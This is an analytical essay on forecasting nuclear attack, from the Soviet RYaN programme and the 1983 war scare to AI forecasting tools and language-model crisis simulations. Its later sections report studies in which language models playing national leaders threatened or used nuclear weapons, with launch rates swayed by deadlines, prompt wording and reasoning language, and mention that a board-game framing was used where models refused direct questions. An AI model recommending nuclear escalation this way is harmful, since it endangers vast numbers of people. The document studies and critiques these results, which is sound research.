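Sensors can record a rocket's heat or a collapsed roof, but not a decision to attack. A head of state may order preparations and never attack, or may decide to attack only minutes before a launch, so a model that estimates the chance of an attack next week may be forecasting a decision that no one has made yet.

Even a confirmed launch does not show what the attacker intends. *Bolt Out of the Blue* (War on the Rocks, 2018), by a naval officer and a specialist in detecting nuclear explosions, points out that incoming missiles do not necessarily mean nuclear war, since Strategic Command has itself sought long-range missiles with conventional warheads. It argues that only what happens when a missile reaches its target makes an attack unambiguously nuclear. A president considering launch under attack would have to decide before then.

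Strategic warning therefore relies on indicators, observable signs such as troop movements that analysts expect to precede an attack. The Soviet Union made the best-documented attempt to forecast a nuclear attack from such signs.

### A score for Soviet safety

In the 1980s the Soviet KGB ran a programme called RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". Some documents call it VRYaN, with the V standing for "surprise". The name covered both a worldwide search for signs of a Western attack and a computer model in Moscow. Most public information about the model comes from a 1990 report by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which the National Archives has published in redacted form.

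According to the board, the KGB began using the model in 1979. It contained 40,000 weighted pieces of data, reportedly based on the military, political and economic factors that Soviet specialists thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 employees entered new data. The model's output was a score for Soviet power relative to American power, which was fixed at 100. KGB experts considered the Soviet Union safe at 60, preferred 70, and treated 40 as a critical threshold. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45.

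The score measured relative strength. KGB analysts inferred intent from it by assuming that the United States might attack if it gained decisive superiority. More data could make the score more precise without testing that assumption.

The weights were also a matter of judgement. Suppose the Soviet economy was 35% as strong as the American one and the Soviet military 65% as strong. Equal weights would give a score of 50. Giving the economy two-thirds of the weight would lower the score to 45, and giving it five-sixths would lower the score to the critical 40, even if neither country had changed.

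The board's evidence only partly supports Horowitz and colleagues' description of the program as a means of telling Soviet leaders when they would have to strike first. A partly redacted passage mentions a pre-emptive attack within weeks of the score falling below 40, but the board found no sign that the model was tied to military plans, and it could not tell how far the scores influenced the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee. The board suspected that a numerical score appealed to leaders who had nearly all trained as engineers, which is plausible but is a guess about their psychology.

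### What officers had to report

The search for indicators was much broader than the model. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, describes a February 1983 telegram instructing KGB officers in London to watch possible evacuation sites, the amount of blood in blood banks, and the heads of churches and banks. A later catalogue, which the University of Maryland's digital archive dates to November 1984, listed 292 indicators under five headings: political, military, intelligence, civil defence and economic. The Stasi, East Germany's security service, reported that it could cover 226 of them to some degree.

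Some indicators on a list that long will appear by coincidence. If each of the 226 indicators had a 2% chance of appearing for an innocent reason in a given month, officers would see four or five a month on average, and at least one in about 99 months out of 100. Large exercises would also set off several indicators at once, because troops fly in, put on protective suits and change their communications. Counting these as separate pieces of evidence would be the same mistake as treating two sensors with a shared fault as independent.

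The demand for reports made the data worse. The board found that in March 1984 the London office sent Moscow a top-priority cable about a cruise missile exercise, using information from a British newspaper. A junior officer sent another urgent message after hearing a BBC report. Officers also forwarded a story about a local campaign for blood donors because their instructions asked about blood drives. Headquarters praised the story as especially interesting. By then most of the officers were sceptical of the effort, but they kept sending whatever they could find.

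Suppose officers see 100 ambiguous events a month, 10 of which look threatening. If they report everything, 10% of the reports look threatening. If headquarters rewards alarming news and the officers report all 10 threatening events but only 10 of the other 90, the share rises to 50%. A program trained on the reports could not distinguish this change from a real increase in danger.

American analysts made a different mistake with missing data. When some Soviet units raised their readiness in November 1983, the analysts assumed that units they had no information about had not raised theirs. The board called this assumption potentially dangerous. A programmer who replaces missing values with zeros builds the same assumption into software, where it is harder to notice.

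In August 1984 a senior KGB officer told Markus Wolf, the Stasi's foreign intelligence chief, that they had to avoid being deceived by their own indicators, and Wolf stressed the need to know the actual situation. Yet the KGB was still producing monthly RYaN reports in April 1989, long after relations with the West had improved.

### RYaN and the war scare of 1983

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO staffs rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, later claimed that Moscow had sent telegrams suggesting a real countdown might have begun. Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on alert. The board concluded that some Soviet leaders had genuinely feared an attack, though it called its account only a "plausible interpretation" of incomplete evidence. The Strategist's *America's greatest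 intelligence failure?* goes further and describes a world on the brink of nuclear war.

The strongest dissent is *The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020), which draws on archives from across the former Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. Miles concludes that RYaN was "nowhere near operational" during Able Archer and was still a research project on using computers in intelligence work. He also shows that the claim that war was close rests largely on four versions of Gordievsky's recollections. Russian memoirs of the period do not mention Able Archer, and several sources treat the shooting down of a Korean airliner that September as the greater danger. In July 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB and later the Soviet leader, told the Stasi's chief that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one.

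The Stasi's files partly support Miles. They show that the KGB created a division to coordinate RYaN only in July 1984 and that East German collection did not begin in earnest until 1985. But the London telegram shows that KGB officers had orders to look for signs of attack before the exercise. The KGB's own archives remain largely closed, and East European files are an imperfect guide to what Soviet leaders believed.

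American officials at the time mostly suspected that Soviet leaders were feigning their fear of war. An intelligence estimate of May 1984 stated confidently that those leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict. According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2021), Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, later recalled that the president had read Gordievsky's reports in the context of a Soviet propaganda campaign. The National Security Archive argues that Soviet leaders were both afraid and posturing.

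That seems the most likely answer, since some leaders could be frightened while others exploited the fear. The evidence that RYaN brought the world close to war in November 1983 is weak. Even Gordievsky said the telegrams listed a countdown to attack as one of several explanations for a supposed alert at American bases. There is better evidence that reporting demands distorted the data, although most of the London examples date from 1984 and many probably come from Gordievsky too.

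The board mainly criticized the 1984 estimate for giving a single answer on thin evidence. It recommended setting out each major explanation with rough weights for its likelihood and for the harm that would follow from wrongly rejecting it. The same approach would suit machine forecasts. Even if a model puts the chance that an adversary is bluffing at 80%, the other 20% may deserve more attention if it means the adversary is frightened enough to strike.

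### The missing examples

RYaN's designers had no record of a surprise nuclear attack to draw indicators from. Horowitz and colleagues argue that today's designers have the same problem, because no data exist on what would reliably indicate an imminent pre-emptive nuclear attack. Hand-written rules do not solve it, because the analysts who write them do not know the right indicators either. A learned model could at best flag behaviour as abnormal. Horowitz and colleagues add that a country preparing to strike first might look much like one preparing to launch under attack because it fears a first strike.

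A model could learn to forecast a nuclear attack from related events. Conventional wars provide many examples of armies moving fuel, calling up reservists and massing at a border, and some of these signs would probably precede a nuclear war that grew out of a conventional one. A large nuclear attack might also require visible preparation. In the early 1980s, most Soviet missile submarines were in port and needed several days to reach full readiness, and the bombers needed hours or days.

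American intelligence estimated that 95% of the Soviet silo-based missile force could launch within several minutes. An attack by those missiles alone could involve almost none of the steps that precede conventional wars, so a model trained on those wars could have difficulty forecasting it.

Exercises would teach a model how nuclear forces behave when they rehearse, but every example would be labelled "no attack". Exercises can also hide a real operation, as in 1968, when the Soviet Union used Warsaw Pact exercises as cover for moving troops into Czechoslovakia. American exercises usually begin with political friction and rise through higher alert levels, according to War on the Rocks. A model trained on them would learn a pattern of slow build-up and could give false reassurance before a sudden attack.

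Force movements are the most promising source, since satellites and intercepted signals supply plenty of data on them. Anomaly detection, which flags departures from a learned pattern, needs no examples of attacks if it has records of enough ordinary days. In spring 1984, more than 148 surface ships and probably close to 50 submarines took part in a Soviet naval exercise, and the dispersal of missile submarines was the most extensive that American intelligence had ever detected. A good anomaly detector would rightly have raised an alarm, but no attack followed. The board believed the Soviet forces were practising because they themselves feared an attack.

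Machine learning can therefore help estimate an adversary's readiness to attack, but not its intent. Knowing that an adversary's submarines have left port is useful whatever the reason they left. Estimating whether their departure means a 5% or a 50% chance of attack requires a record of how often such departures led to nuclear attacks, and none has so far. Engineers can still produce a percentage, but they cannot check its calibration.

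### How well forecasters score

Developers can test forecasting tools on events other than nuclear attack. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25.

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with people on 200 questions whose answers no one yet knew. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, had an average Brier score of 0.096, where lower is better. Members of the public averaged 0.121 and the best model 0.122. By October 2025, the benchmark's difficulty-adjusted scores were 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters. Newer models may have closed that gap. But the benchmark mixed economics, weather and other subjects, and many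 of its conflict questions asked whether violence in a country would exceed its recent average, so skill at those questions is only indirect evidence of skill at forecasting a new war.

Average scores also hide performance on rare events. Suppose a new war begins in 5 of 1,000 cases, where each case is one country in one month. A forecaster who always says 0% scores 0.0050. Another gives 30% to those five cases and to 20 others, and 0% to the rest, and scores 0.0043. The second forecaster has narrowed 1,000 cases to 25 without missing a war, yet the scores differ by less than a thousandth. Including continuing wars in the test hides performance on new wars even more, because a program can do well on continuing wars by predicting that this month will resemble the last.

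*The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* (Mueller and Rauh, 2022) examines outbreaks of conflict in previously peaceful countries. Past violence is a strong guide to renewed fighting but is little help where there has been none, so Mueller and Rauh extracted topics from more than four million newspaper articles. They argue that forecasts of these outbreaks can be worth acting on because prevention costs far less than war. That reasoning applies to aid or mediation, which do limited harm if the forecast is wrong, but not to a missile strike.

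Commercial claims are harder to assess. Rhombus Power, an American company that sells forecasting software to the military, made about 32,000 predictions with one product in 2023, and 25,000 were accurate, according to The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* (2026). That is an accuracy rate of 78%, with about 19 wrong predictions a day. The rate is hard to interpret without knowing the questions, because a program that always answers "no" is usually right about rare events. The retired general Stanley McChrystal, who advises Rhombus, has written that the company predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine better than the American national security apparatus did. Even if he is correct, judging the software also requires knowing how many invasions it predicted that never came.

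### Left of launch

"Left of launch" means action against a missile before it is fired. The term comes from military planners' practice of drawing a missile's flight as a timeline running from left to right. The methods include cyberattack, sabotage and strikes on launchers. Forecasting matters here because a commander has to decide when to act before a launch has proved the threat.

The New Republic traces the first public use of "left-of-launch" to a 2014 memo between the chiefs of the US Army and Navy, which proposed this and other non-kinetic defences, meaning defences that do not physically strike a target. A 2019 review of missile defence listed attack operations alongside interceptors and protective measures. Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists criticised this as a first-strike capability labelled as defence. The magazine also argues that sabotage set back North Korean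 missile tests during Obama's presidency. However, new missiles often fail without sabotage, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much it contributed.

The magazine's larger claim is that the kind of AI used to find Iranian leaders in 2026 will be used in nuclear operations and make pre-emptive strikes easier to order. The public evidence for each part of that claim is uneven.

| Claim | Public evidence | What is inferred |
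|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon wants ways to stop missiles before launch | The 2014 memo and the 2019 review | Which countries' nuclear forces current plans cover |
| The Air Force is buying AI for strategic decisions | A $200 million contract with Rhombus | That nuclear commanders use the product |
| Rhombus tracks North Korean launches | A 2024 trade-press report that did not name the government client | That the tracking supports strikes before launch |
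| AI will encourage strikes on nuclear forces | Its reported use in attacks on Iran | That commanders would treat a nuclear power in the same way |

The documents show an interest in acting before launch and, separately, spending on predictive software. They do not show that an American commander has used a machine forecast to plan a strike on another country's nuclear weapons. Such a programme could be secret, but a contract and an analogy with Iran are not enough evidence to infer that it exists.

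### When a forecast helps cause an attack

The danger does not depend on one company's product. Suppose a government expects a loss of 100, in arbitrary units, if its enemy strikes first, and a loss of 80 if it strikes first itself and surviving enemy missiles retaliate. In this crude model, striking first reduces the expected loss only if the chance of an enemy attack exceeds 80%. If better tracking and sabotage leave fewer enemy missiles to retaliate, and the loss from striking first falls to 30, the threshold falls to 30%. A government that forecasts a 40% chance of attack would then reduce its expected loss by striking first, whereas before it would have done better to wait.

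The enemy can do this calculation too, and may respond by dispersing its missiles, shortening its launch procedures or delegating authority, which all look like preparation for an attack. The first government's software then raises its forecast. If each round of reactions raises the forecast by half as much as the one before, an initial rise of 2 percentage points grows to a total of 4. If each round adds 90% as much, the total is 20. If the reactions do not shrink, the forecast keeps rising until someone interrupts the cycle or attacks. John Shanahan, a retired general who directed the Pentagon's AI centre, has described widespread AI monitoring of other states' nuclear forces as especially destabilising.

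States that doubt their missiles would survive a first strike have the most reason to react early. Horowitz and colleagues report that Chinese officials worry more about missing a disarming attack than about a false alarm, and that China is investing in decision-support systems partly for that reason. A lower alarm threshold makes sense for Beijing, but it also produces more Chinese alerts that an American forecasting tool has to interpret.

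Pre-emption also makes it harder to judge whether the forecast was right. If the government strikes first, no one can find out whether the enemy would have attacked. If the enemy launches because it detects preparations for that strike, the forecast looks correct even though it helped cause the attack. A model later trained on this history would learn to treat the original warning signs as reliable.

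The same software could slow the cycle if officials used it to check their fears. Rhombus claims that it helped calm a confrontation between India and Pakistan by showing that activity at Pakistani bases was not nuclear escalation, though it could have looked like it. No public evidence confirms this, but using the software this way is sensible, because a mistaken forecast does far less damage if it prompts a telephone call than if it prompts a strike. During Able Archer, Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of US Air Forces in Europe, saw Warsaw Pact forces go on alert and feared an attack. Miles recounts that Perroots instructed American forces not to raise their readiness to match.

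## Planning a response: decision aids and crisis simulations with language models

Software could help staff update, compare and describe a president's prepared response options. Language models could also play an enemy leader, so that planners can see how a crisis might unfold. Several researchers have put language models into simulated crises, and the results depend heavily on the simulation's design.

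### How options reach a president

American nuclear planning begins with the president's written guidance on the purposes of the weapons. The secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff turn this guidance into more specific instructions. Strategic Command's planners then match weapons to targets, calculate the damage and schedule the strikes so that one warhead's explosion does not destroy the next. They group the strikes into options that differ in size and type of target. A military aide who stays close to the president carries a summary of the options in a briefcase known as the nuclear football.

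The earliest plans offered little choice. John Rubel, a Pentagon official who attended a briefing on the first joint war plan in 1960, later recalled a general asking whether the United States could leave China out of the attack if China was not fighting. The head of Strategic Air Command replied that it could, but he hoped no one would think of it, because it would ruin the plan.

Presidents since Nixon have asked for smaller and more varied options. Since the 1990s, Strategic Command has developed adaptive planning, which means changing an option or building a new one during a crisis. Planners have to repeat much of the original work for each change. They choose a target and a weapon, estimate the damage, check that the new strike does not interfere with others, and get a commander's approval.

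Saltini and colleagues describe how AI could speed this up by updating and re-ranking targets as intelligence arrives. A silo that has just fired its missile, for example, is no longer worth attacking. But the targeting software would rely on data from the warning and decision-support systems, so one false track could change the picture of the attack, the recommended option and the target list together. An officer who saw that all three were consistent might take this as confirmation of the attack.

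Software could assist at five steps, and staff could check its work much more easily at some than at others.

| Step | What software could do | How staff could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve plans | Find existing options that fit the president's aims | Read the plans |
| Check force status | List which missiles, submarines and bombers are ready | Compare the list with the units' own reports |
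| Compare consequences | Set out damage and casualty estimates side by side | Repeat the calculation with other assumptions |
| Simulate the adversary's reply | Play the enemy leader and produce possible responses | Ask specialists; no one can know before the event |
| Draft the briefing | Reduce the options to one screen or a minute of speech | Compare the draft with the full documents, if time allows |

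Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, write that planners have historically preferred systems whose reasoning is transparent, predictable and verifiable. One example is an expert system, which applies a set of rules to a store of facts. Mishra and Reiner expect newer systems to generate and evaluate several courses of action in seconds. This speed would help only if officers could review the results as quickly. If software produces 20 options and a planner needs ten minutes to check each one, the review takes more than three hours.

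### How a list can steer a choice

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) reports a growing international consensus that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising a nuclear launch. A government could follow that principle and still let software influence the outcome by having it prepare the list of options, which involves choosing which ones to leave out and how to rank and describe the rest.

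Ranking options requires someone to decide how much each consequence matters. Suppose option A would destroy 90% of its intended targets and kill 2 million people, while option B would destroy 60% and kill 200,000. A program scores each option as the share of targets destroyed minus k times the deaths in millions. If k is 0.1, A ranks first, with a score of 0.70 to B's 0.58. If k is 0.2, B ranks first, with 0.56 to A's 0.50. The developer's choice of k, perhaps made years earlier, therefore determines which option ranks first, and a president who sees only the ranking would not know this.

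Waiting destroys nothing and kills no one, so it scores 0 and ranks last with either value of k. Yet it is the only choice that gives staff time to discover that the alarm was false. The formula has no term for that benefit, so changing k cannot account for it.

Leaving an option off a list has a stronger effect than ranking it last. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight language models to choose from fixed lists of actions, then repeated a sample of the questions with "None of the above" added. In questions about arms control, where the original choices were to cooperate or not, the models rejected both in 14 of 24 responses and each time proposed cooperating on certain conditions. The original list had left out the answer the models gave most often, and the first results alone would not have shown this.

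The order in which options are listed can also affect a model's choice. When Jensen and colleagues randomly shuffled the two arms-control options, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick picked whichever came second 65% of the time. This was the largest order effect they found, and most were small. Even so, the result is a reason not to let a model rank options in a single pass.

Wording can make an option seem safer than it is. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 played a national leader and described several nuclear strikes as "controlled" and "strictly limited to military targets". Those words describe the attacker's intent, but the country under attack would see nuclear explosions and have to guess whether more were coming.

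Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that AI could overwhelm decision-makers with information in a crisis. A longer briefing is therefore not a remedy, and someone has to cut the material down. It would be safer to give a president a short list of options that always includes waiting, shows the main assumption behind each ranking, and names one option that the staff considered and rejected.

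### The first crisis simulations

Simulating the adversary's reply is the step researchers have studied most. The best-known early experiment is reported in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), which tested five models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, an early version of GPT-4 that had not been trained to follow instructions, Claude 2 and Llama 2. In each run, one model controlled eight invented nations for 14 simulated days. The nations could choose among 27 actions, from negotiation to a full nuclear attack, and each run began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no crisis.

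The researchers ran each combination ten times and calculated an escalation score that gave violent and nuclear actions the most weight. According to Jensen and colleagues, most of the models escalated, some fell into arms races, and in rare cases these ended in nuclear use. The escalation came in sudden jumps that followed no reliable pattern. Developers have since replaced all five models, so the experiment is now mainly of historical interest. It also included no human players for comparison.

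*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) tested teams drawn from 214 national-security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and had models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation simulate the same teams. The researchers compared how often people and models chose each of a set of military and diplomatic actions, none of them nuclear. The experts and models broadly agreed, but the models' responses could be more aggressive and shifted with changes to the scenario. Payne later described the models as "significantly more aggressive" than the experts, which is stronger than the original finding.

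Lamparth and colleagues also found that describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to what the models did. This result matters more for planning, because a tool meant to predict how a particular enemy leader will respond has to represent that leader's character. Newer models may do this better, but a developer would have to show that they do.

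### Payne's nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne, a scholar of strategy at King's College London, ran a longer simulation with three newer models: GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models led two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Some scenarios had a deadline, and the others could run for up to 40 turns.

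On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 described actions. Payne had placed these on a hidden scale from −95 (complete surrender) to 1,000 (all-out nuclear war). The use of tactical nuclear weapons, which are designed for use on or near a battlefield, began at 450. Threats of nuclear attack on the enemy's homeland began at 850.

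Payne reports the results as percentages. Each model played 14 sides, counting both sides of the game against itself, so the percentages correspond to these numbers:

| Model | Reached tactical nuclear use | Reached strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2 of 14 |

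At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95%). Threats and strikes rarely made an opponent back down. The other side reduced its own level of force after 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions, and after 18% of the actions that used tactical nuclear weapons. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minor one to surrender.

Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because of the simulation's random accidents, which replaced 5–15% of nuclear-level actions with ones one to three steps more severe. At least one accident occurred in 86% of the games. TechSpot's report on the study (Jacobs, in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*) describes these accidents as actions the models chose, but Payne's software imposed them.

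In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 reached tactical nuclear use on one of the six sides it played. In games with a deadline, it did so on all eight. The difference is probably too large to be chance, but each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the story. A developer who tested a model only in crises without deadlines could still badly misjudge how it would behave in a crisis with one.

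The study's closest test of the planning task is how well the models predicted each other's actions. In games without deadlines, Claude's predictions missed by an average of 85 points on the scale, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. Some individual errors were disastrous. In one game, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns. On the last turn, Gemini predicted a conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's habit of not following through, but GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear campaign. In another game, Gemini wrote that repeated empty threats might be masking a real strike, but it still predicted only another threat.

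Like the programs that forecast continuing wars, a planning tool could build up a good record by predicting more of the same and still miss the point at which the adversary changes course.

### Rewording, rerunning and translating

Even a tool that predicts well is of limited use if it gives two officers different answers to the same question. Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) tested language models for this inconsistency in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, having the models write recommendations instead of choosing from a fixed list. They found that rewording a prompt, or running the same prompt again, changed what the models recommended.

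Jensen and colleagues tested consistency on a much larger scale. Specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and added sentences that raised the pressure, producing 9,514 prompts. Eight models each answered every prompt five times, giving 380,560 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose among taking no forceful action, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons.

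The share of responses that chose a nuclear option, either threat or use, ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 to 23% for Zhipu's GLM-4.7. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model chose nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its responses. A model's five answers all matched on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, with the share ranging from 13% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 42% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

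Some of this variation comes from the test itself, because the researchers shuffled the options on every run and used a setting that adds randomness to each word the model produces. Reducing the randomness would make the model repeat one answer but would not make that answer more reliable. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

A staff officer who asks a model a question only once cannot see how much its answers vary. Suppose the model recommends a nuclear threat in 20% of runs. A single query has an 80% chance of returning something milder, and the officer would then conclude that the tool advises restraint. Even after five queries, there is a 33% chance that the threat has never appeared. A tool that ran each question many times and showed the spread of answers would at least reveal this variation.

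Adding two sentences, one saying that the country's survival was at stake and the other raising a strategic nuclear strike as an option, increased the nuclear share by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM. The share did not change significantly for the other five models. The country being advised had a larger effect. Averaged over all eight models, the nuclear share was 31% when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States.

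That difference matters for simulating an adversary. It may partly reflect real policy, since a quarter of the sampled responses about China mentioned the country's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. But no one knows how often North Korea would really make a nuclear threat in these situations, so no one can tell whether 31% is too high or too low. A planner who treated that figure as a forecast would be relying on what the model had learned from text about North Korea, much of it written by foreigners.

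Language has an even larger effect in some models. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models a single decision in a board-game version of a crisis. Each model advised a nuclear-armed country facing an opponent without nuclear weapons, and chose a level of pressure from 0 to 10, where 10 meant a nuclear launch. Touchent tested three situations in four languages and ran each combination 30 times per model, for a total of 3,240 runs.

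Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of English runs and no Japanese runs when its side was already winning and had no need to launch. When the two sides were level, it launched in 93% of English runs and 17% of Japanese runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro also launched less often in Japanese when it was winning. Five other models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, launched in most runs in every language.

Touchent then tried to separate the effect of the prompt's language from that of the reasoning language, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the situation where it was winning. Given an English prompt, the model launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and in 37% when told to reason in Japanese. The original English prompt had led to launches in 40% of runs, so adding only a seemingly harmless instruction to do all the analysis in English more than doubled the launch rate.

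The reason Japanese has this effect is uncertain. Touchent suggests the cause is that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons dwells more on the victims, and the model's Japanese reasoning did contain more moral language. But Touchent proposed this explanation after seeing the result, and the test used only a few languages. Whatever the cause, planners who want to simulate a Russian or Chinese leader would have to decide which language the model should reason in, and that choice might change the answer.

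### Whether the games invite escalation

GPT-5.2 appears in all three of the 2026 studies, which makes it possible to compare one model's behaviour across very different games.

| Study | Situation | How often GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Touchent | One move; launching guarantees victory and the enemy cannot retaliate | 93–100% of runs |
| Payne | Many turns, with a deadline | 8 of 8 sides |
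| Payne | Many turns, no deadline | 1 of 6 sides |
| Jensen and colleagues | One recommendation; no winner or loser | Under 2% of responses |

The measures vary, but no difference in counting could explain a range this wide. A headline figure such as Payne's 95% therefore describes a particular combination of models and rules, not the chance that a language model would recommend nuclear use to a real president.

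The rules of two of these games favour escalation, and under them a launch is the correct move. In Payne's simulation, the side that chose the more forceful action generally gained territory in proportion to the difference in force, and a large enough lead won the game. Some prompts included a warning that the model's opportunity might not come again. Touchent told the model that the leadership expected it to win, and deliberately left out civilians and retaliation to see whether it would show any restraint without them.

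War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* describes a test of how much a wargame's rules affect escalation. Two wargamers had AI players run two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, through a border crisis. The players set their own aims and wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a list. They avoided war, and did so again after Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. When the wargamers gave Red the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

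This suggests that the objective causes the escalation. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie offer a rival explanation, that models learn from strategic writing that covers coercion far more than compromise. The wargamers concede that a few runs of each version cannot settle the question. Both explanations could be right, since an objective might lead a model to draw on the coercive writing. Researchers could test this by running the same crisis several hundred times with and without an objective, and with and without a list of moves.

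The objection to the rules is a good reason to distrust the percentages, but it is only partly reassuring, because real governments also have objectives and deadlines. A staff officer using a planning tool would naturally type in what the president wants to achieve, and the War on the Rocks players stopped looking for a way out of the crisis when they were given such a goal.

Another objection is that playing a leader in a game differs from advising one. Touchent chose the board-game format partly because several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. Such refusals may not be a reliable safeguard, because a military customer could ask for a version that does not refuse. That version would also have its own instructions and classified documents, and Jensen and colleagues recommend testing any such system separately. The game results could overstate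 or understate the danger, and finding out which would require testing the actual product.

The comparison with people is weak as well. The simulations by Payne, Touchent, and Jensen and colleagues had no human players. Lamparth and colleagues included human experts, but those experts knew that no one would die. The historical record is no better as a standard, because no nuclear power has used nuclear weapons in a crisis with another. Payne considers that luck may partly explain this record, in which case it would exaggerate human restraint. It is plausible that language models are more willing than people to use nuclear weapons, but these simulations have not established it.

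The age of the models is a more ordinary problem. The newest models in the three studies, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, came out between December 2025 and February 2026, so none of the studies covers models released in the second half of 2026. Results can differ widely even between models from the same developer. In English, Opus 4.6 never launched in Touchent's game unless it was losing, whereas Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs when the sides were level. A newer model could be more or less restrained, so researchers have to repeat the tests for each one.

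### Searching for escalation paths

Supporters can argue for these simulations without claiming that models make good decisions. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argues that the Pentagon should use AI and language models to help it understand escalation pathways. He opposes giving them a larger part in launching weapons because he thinks the risks of reducing human involvement probably outweigh the benefits. Payne argues that simulations are useful for research because models can play thousands of games that would be far too expensive to run with people.

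The argument is strongest for rare events. Suppose a crisis has a 1% chance of leading to war by a route the staff has never considered. Ten war games with human players would have about a 10% chance of producing that route at least once, while 300 simulated games would have a 95% chance. The simulation can be useful even if its frequencies are wrong. A planner who reads that a damaged satellite led both sides to disperse their missiles can judge whether that sequence makes sense without believing it happens 1% of the time.

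Playing 300 games with one model does not give 300 independent attempts. If the model never generates some kind of move, more games will not add it. Payne's models never made a concession in 21 games, so a staff that relied on them would have seen many ways for a crisis to lead to war and very few ways to end it. The Cuban missile crisis ended partly because Kennedy secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. Simulations that never produce such a trade would leave out an option that a president needs to know about.

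Planners could reduce this problem by using several models, since Jensen and colleagues found significant differences in escalation choices between 27 of the 28 pairs of models they compared. They could also let players write their own moves, as the War on the Rocks wargamers did, and require some of the simulated leaders to look for a settlement. These steps would widen the search, although models trained on much the same books would probably still miss some of the same possibilities.

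The best evidence for Peters's proposal would come from a controlled comparison. One group of planners would study a crisis with a model's help, and another would study it for the same amount of time with a few extra human colleagues instead. Specialists who did not know which group had produced each escalation path would then judge whether it was plausible. The researchers would also have to count the implausible paths. If a model added 50 paths and only five were plausible, the staff would have spent much of their time reading the other 45.

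Historical crises could provide a second test if their archives opened after a model's training ended. The model would receive only what officials knew at the time, and researchers would check whether it identified dangers that the new documents revealed. Few crises would qualify, and a model might have learned the outcome from older books. None of the simulations described here included either test. Jensen and colleagues say future research should collect expert answers to their scenarios and study people working with models.

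The timing of a search for scenarios matters as much as its accuracy. In peacetime, a planner can discard an absurd scenario after a few minutes and may have months to act on a good one, for example by changing a procedure or setting up a hotline. During an attack, there would be no time to run the search properly or check its results. Tong Zhao of Princeton University, whom Jacobs quotes, says that major powers already use AI in war games, though it is uncertain how far they use it in real military decisions. He expects planners to have stronger incentives to rely on AI when time is very short.

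## Experiments on people who receive automated advice

Automation bias means following a machine's wrong advice despite contrary evidence, and it could lead a warning officer to send a false alarm up the chain of command. Algorithm aversion means preferring one's own judgement even though the machine has been more reliable, and it could lead the officer to hold back a real warning. Accidents with automated air defence have involved both errors. An operator may also fail to act because the software raised no alert, which researchers call an error of omission.

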